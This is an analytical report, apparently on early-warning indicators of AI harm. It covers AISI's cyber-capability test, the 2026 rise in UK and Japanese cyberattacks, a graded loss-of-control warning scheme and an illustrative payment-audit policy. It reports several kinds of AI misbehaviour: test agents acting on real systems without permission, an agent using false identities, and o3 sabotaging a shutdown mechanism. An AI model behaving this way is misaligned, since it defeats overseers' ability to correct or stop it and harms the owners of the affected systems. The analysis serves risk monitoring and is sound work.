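Investment scams that use faked video or voices have the same problem. Complaints to the FBI about all investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but nobody counts the attempts. Older surveys also suggest that only about 5% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to an official or consumer body. Mengesha and colleagues think attempts more likely than not grew faster than losses, but they rightly decline to classify the trend because this is only a guess.

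### Did capability tests warn of the 2026 cyberattacks?

Testers can measure a model's capabilities before many people have used it, so capability tests are an input indicator that might give early warning of attacks. In 2026, a striking test result came several months before attacks rose.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), from AISI, reports that Anthropic's model was the first to complete a simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that the simulated attack would take a person 20 hours.

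| When it happened | Signal | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| April | First model completes AISI's simulated attack | April |
| July | Japan's monthly breach reports pass 200 | Late October |
| September | Britain's "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks begins | 24 November |
| 1–16 October | Japan receives 830 breach reports | Late October |

The British date comes from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC saw no new kinds of weakness being exploited and thought ordinary good practice could prevent nearly all of the attacks. The Japanese figures come from the country's privacy regulator. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com staff, 2026) gives fewer than 200 reports a month from April to June, and *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised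 in Japan since April* (Xinhua, 2026) gives 303 for September. The daily rate of reports was therefore about five times as high in early October as in September.

The order fits a plausible mechanism in which a new ability appears first in the best models and reaches attackers later through cheaper ones. The NCSC attributes the rise largely to freely available attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Casper and Mindermann estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, which would put the start of wider use between July 2026 and April 2027.

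But one case cannot establish a lead time, partly because the length depends on the start and end dates chosen. April to September is five months, while April to the first increase in Japan is three. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI had already estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and counting from that estimate to September would give a lead time of ten months. The NCSC had also forecast that AI tools would almost certainly increase attacks on systems without security updates by 2027.

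The false alarm rate is also unknown. AISI has tested cyber capabilities since 2023, and models have repeatedly set records. To judge April's result as an alarm, researchers would need a threshold chosen in advance and a list of the earlier results that crossed it without a wave of attacks following.

The outcome is uncertain too. ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026) reports that Japan's national cybersecurity office described AI's role as a possibility. Breach reports can also increase without more attacks, because companies share suppliers. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports that a single attack on a Japanese data service on 13 November led to breaches at about 2,200 companies.

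The sequence does show how late an outcome indicator can be. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief gave this warning on 3 November, and that officials said experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the growing number of known weaknesses. Three weeks later, the agency dated the rise in attacks to September. Japan could detect its surge within weeks because companies must report a breach three to five days after discovering it.

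Whether five months would have been enough warning depends on the response. Most organisations could install missing security updates in that time, but many could not replace old systems that no longer receive any.

### Warning levels for loss of control

Some organisations combine evidence into a single warning level. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes one for loss of control. The report uses that term for a state in which operators can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what an AI system does. The scheme borrows from intelligence agencies, which list possible signs of a threat in advance and then watch for them. Its seven signs include deception, resistance to shutdown and acquiring resources without permission.

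| Level | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs anywhere |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Failed controls and harm on a large scale |

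Levels 3 to 5 depend mainly on incidents in real use, so they are likely to come late. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the systems may already be widely used by Level 4, and that AI may act faster than people can respond. The scheme also does not adjust for exposure, so growth in use alone could raise the level.

The first real use of the scheme shows how long the evidence can take to arrive. On 6 August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) assigned Level 2 to a group of incidents in which AI agents under test had acted against real systems without permission. The earliest dated from April, but Anthropic, whose model caused it, found it only about three months later, in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs.

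The rating also required judgement, and another analyst could reasonably have chosen a higher level. One case, the AISI incident in which an agent used false identities, combined three of the seven signs. The description of Level 4 includes such a combination, but it also includes widespread incidents and measurable harm, which were absent.

The lower levels can provide earlier warning because they include evidence from tests, but test results depend on how the test is designed. In one set of experiments that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. In later tests, clearer instructions reduced such behaviour in some models without eliminating it. Such a result is a good reason to test further, but it is weak evidence of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

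### Act on inputs or wait for harm?

The case for acting on inputs is strongest when harm is irreversible, such as a death or the copying of personal data by criminals. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% chance of the worst loss of control should make it a security priority. By the cost-loss rule, that chance justifies spending up to 5% of the loss avoided, which is an enormous sum for a catastrophe. But the 5% chance is hypothetical and has no track record behind it.

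The case for waiting is that early restrictions are sure to do some harm and are often mistaken. About half or more of the warnings from credit growth were false. A regulator who limited driverless cars because their mileage had tripled, or because their crashes had nearly doubled, would have acted while crashes per mile were falling. Many passengers would then have travelled with human drivers instead. More generally, Mengesha and colleagues say that a full analysis should subtract the harm that AI prevents. Restrictions can also delay improvements, such as the drop in undesired responses about self-harm that OpenAI reported for its newer models.

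Waiting for harm before acting works only if the harm becomes visible quickly and people can still correct it. Errors in drafting letters probably meet both conditions, but a slow leak of company files may meet neither.

Much of the disagreement is about what action to take. A ban needs far better evidence than an instruction to install security updates, which is worthwhile even if the predicted attacks never come. In December 2026, the NCSC took a modest step of this kind in response to an input indicator, a test in which two newer models solved AISI's hardest exercise. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* advised exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing security fixes within hours.

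### An illustration of graded triggers

A graded scheme makes each response proportionate to the signal. In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, a company lets AI agents pay its suppliers.

| Signal | What happens | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Payments without human approval double to 100,000 a month | Auditors check a random 10,000 |
| Precursor | The audit finds 8 payments addressed to the wrong account, which the bank stopped | A person approves every payment to a new supplier |
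| Harm | A wrong payment goes through and the company can't recover the money | Agents lose permission to pay until engineers correct the fault |

The doubled input triggers only closer measurement, because it proves nothing by itself. If the auditors had found no errors, the rule of three would have put the upper limit on the error rate at 3 in 10,000, or 30 wrong payments a month. The company could then have ended the extra checks if it decided it could tolerate that many.

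Instead, they found 8, which suggests about 80 a month. Suppose 7 of the 8 were to new suppliers, who receive 5% of all payments. Approving those 5,000 payments at two minutes each would take about 167 hours a month, compared with more than 3,300 hours for all 100,000. Requiring approval only for payments to new suppliers would therefore address most of the known problem in a twentieth of the time. Weighted action counts can help the company choose which uses to audit first.

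Staff may stop reporting near misses if they know that reports lead to restrictions. Random audits reduce this problem because auditors, not staff, choose which payments to examine. The steps also take time. If payments double every three months and an audit takes three months, there are twice as many payments by the time the results arrive. The company should therefore agree the limits in advance, so that it doesn't lose more time deciding.

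The most serious weakness is that harm may come without a precursor. Where one action could do irreversible damage, people have to set the limit at the start, and can relax it as evidence of safety accumulates. For example, an agent with access to the only copy of a hospital's patient records should start without permission to delete anything.
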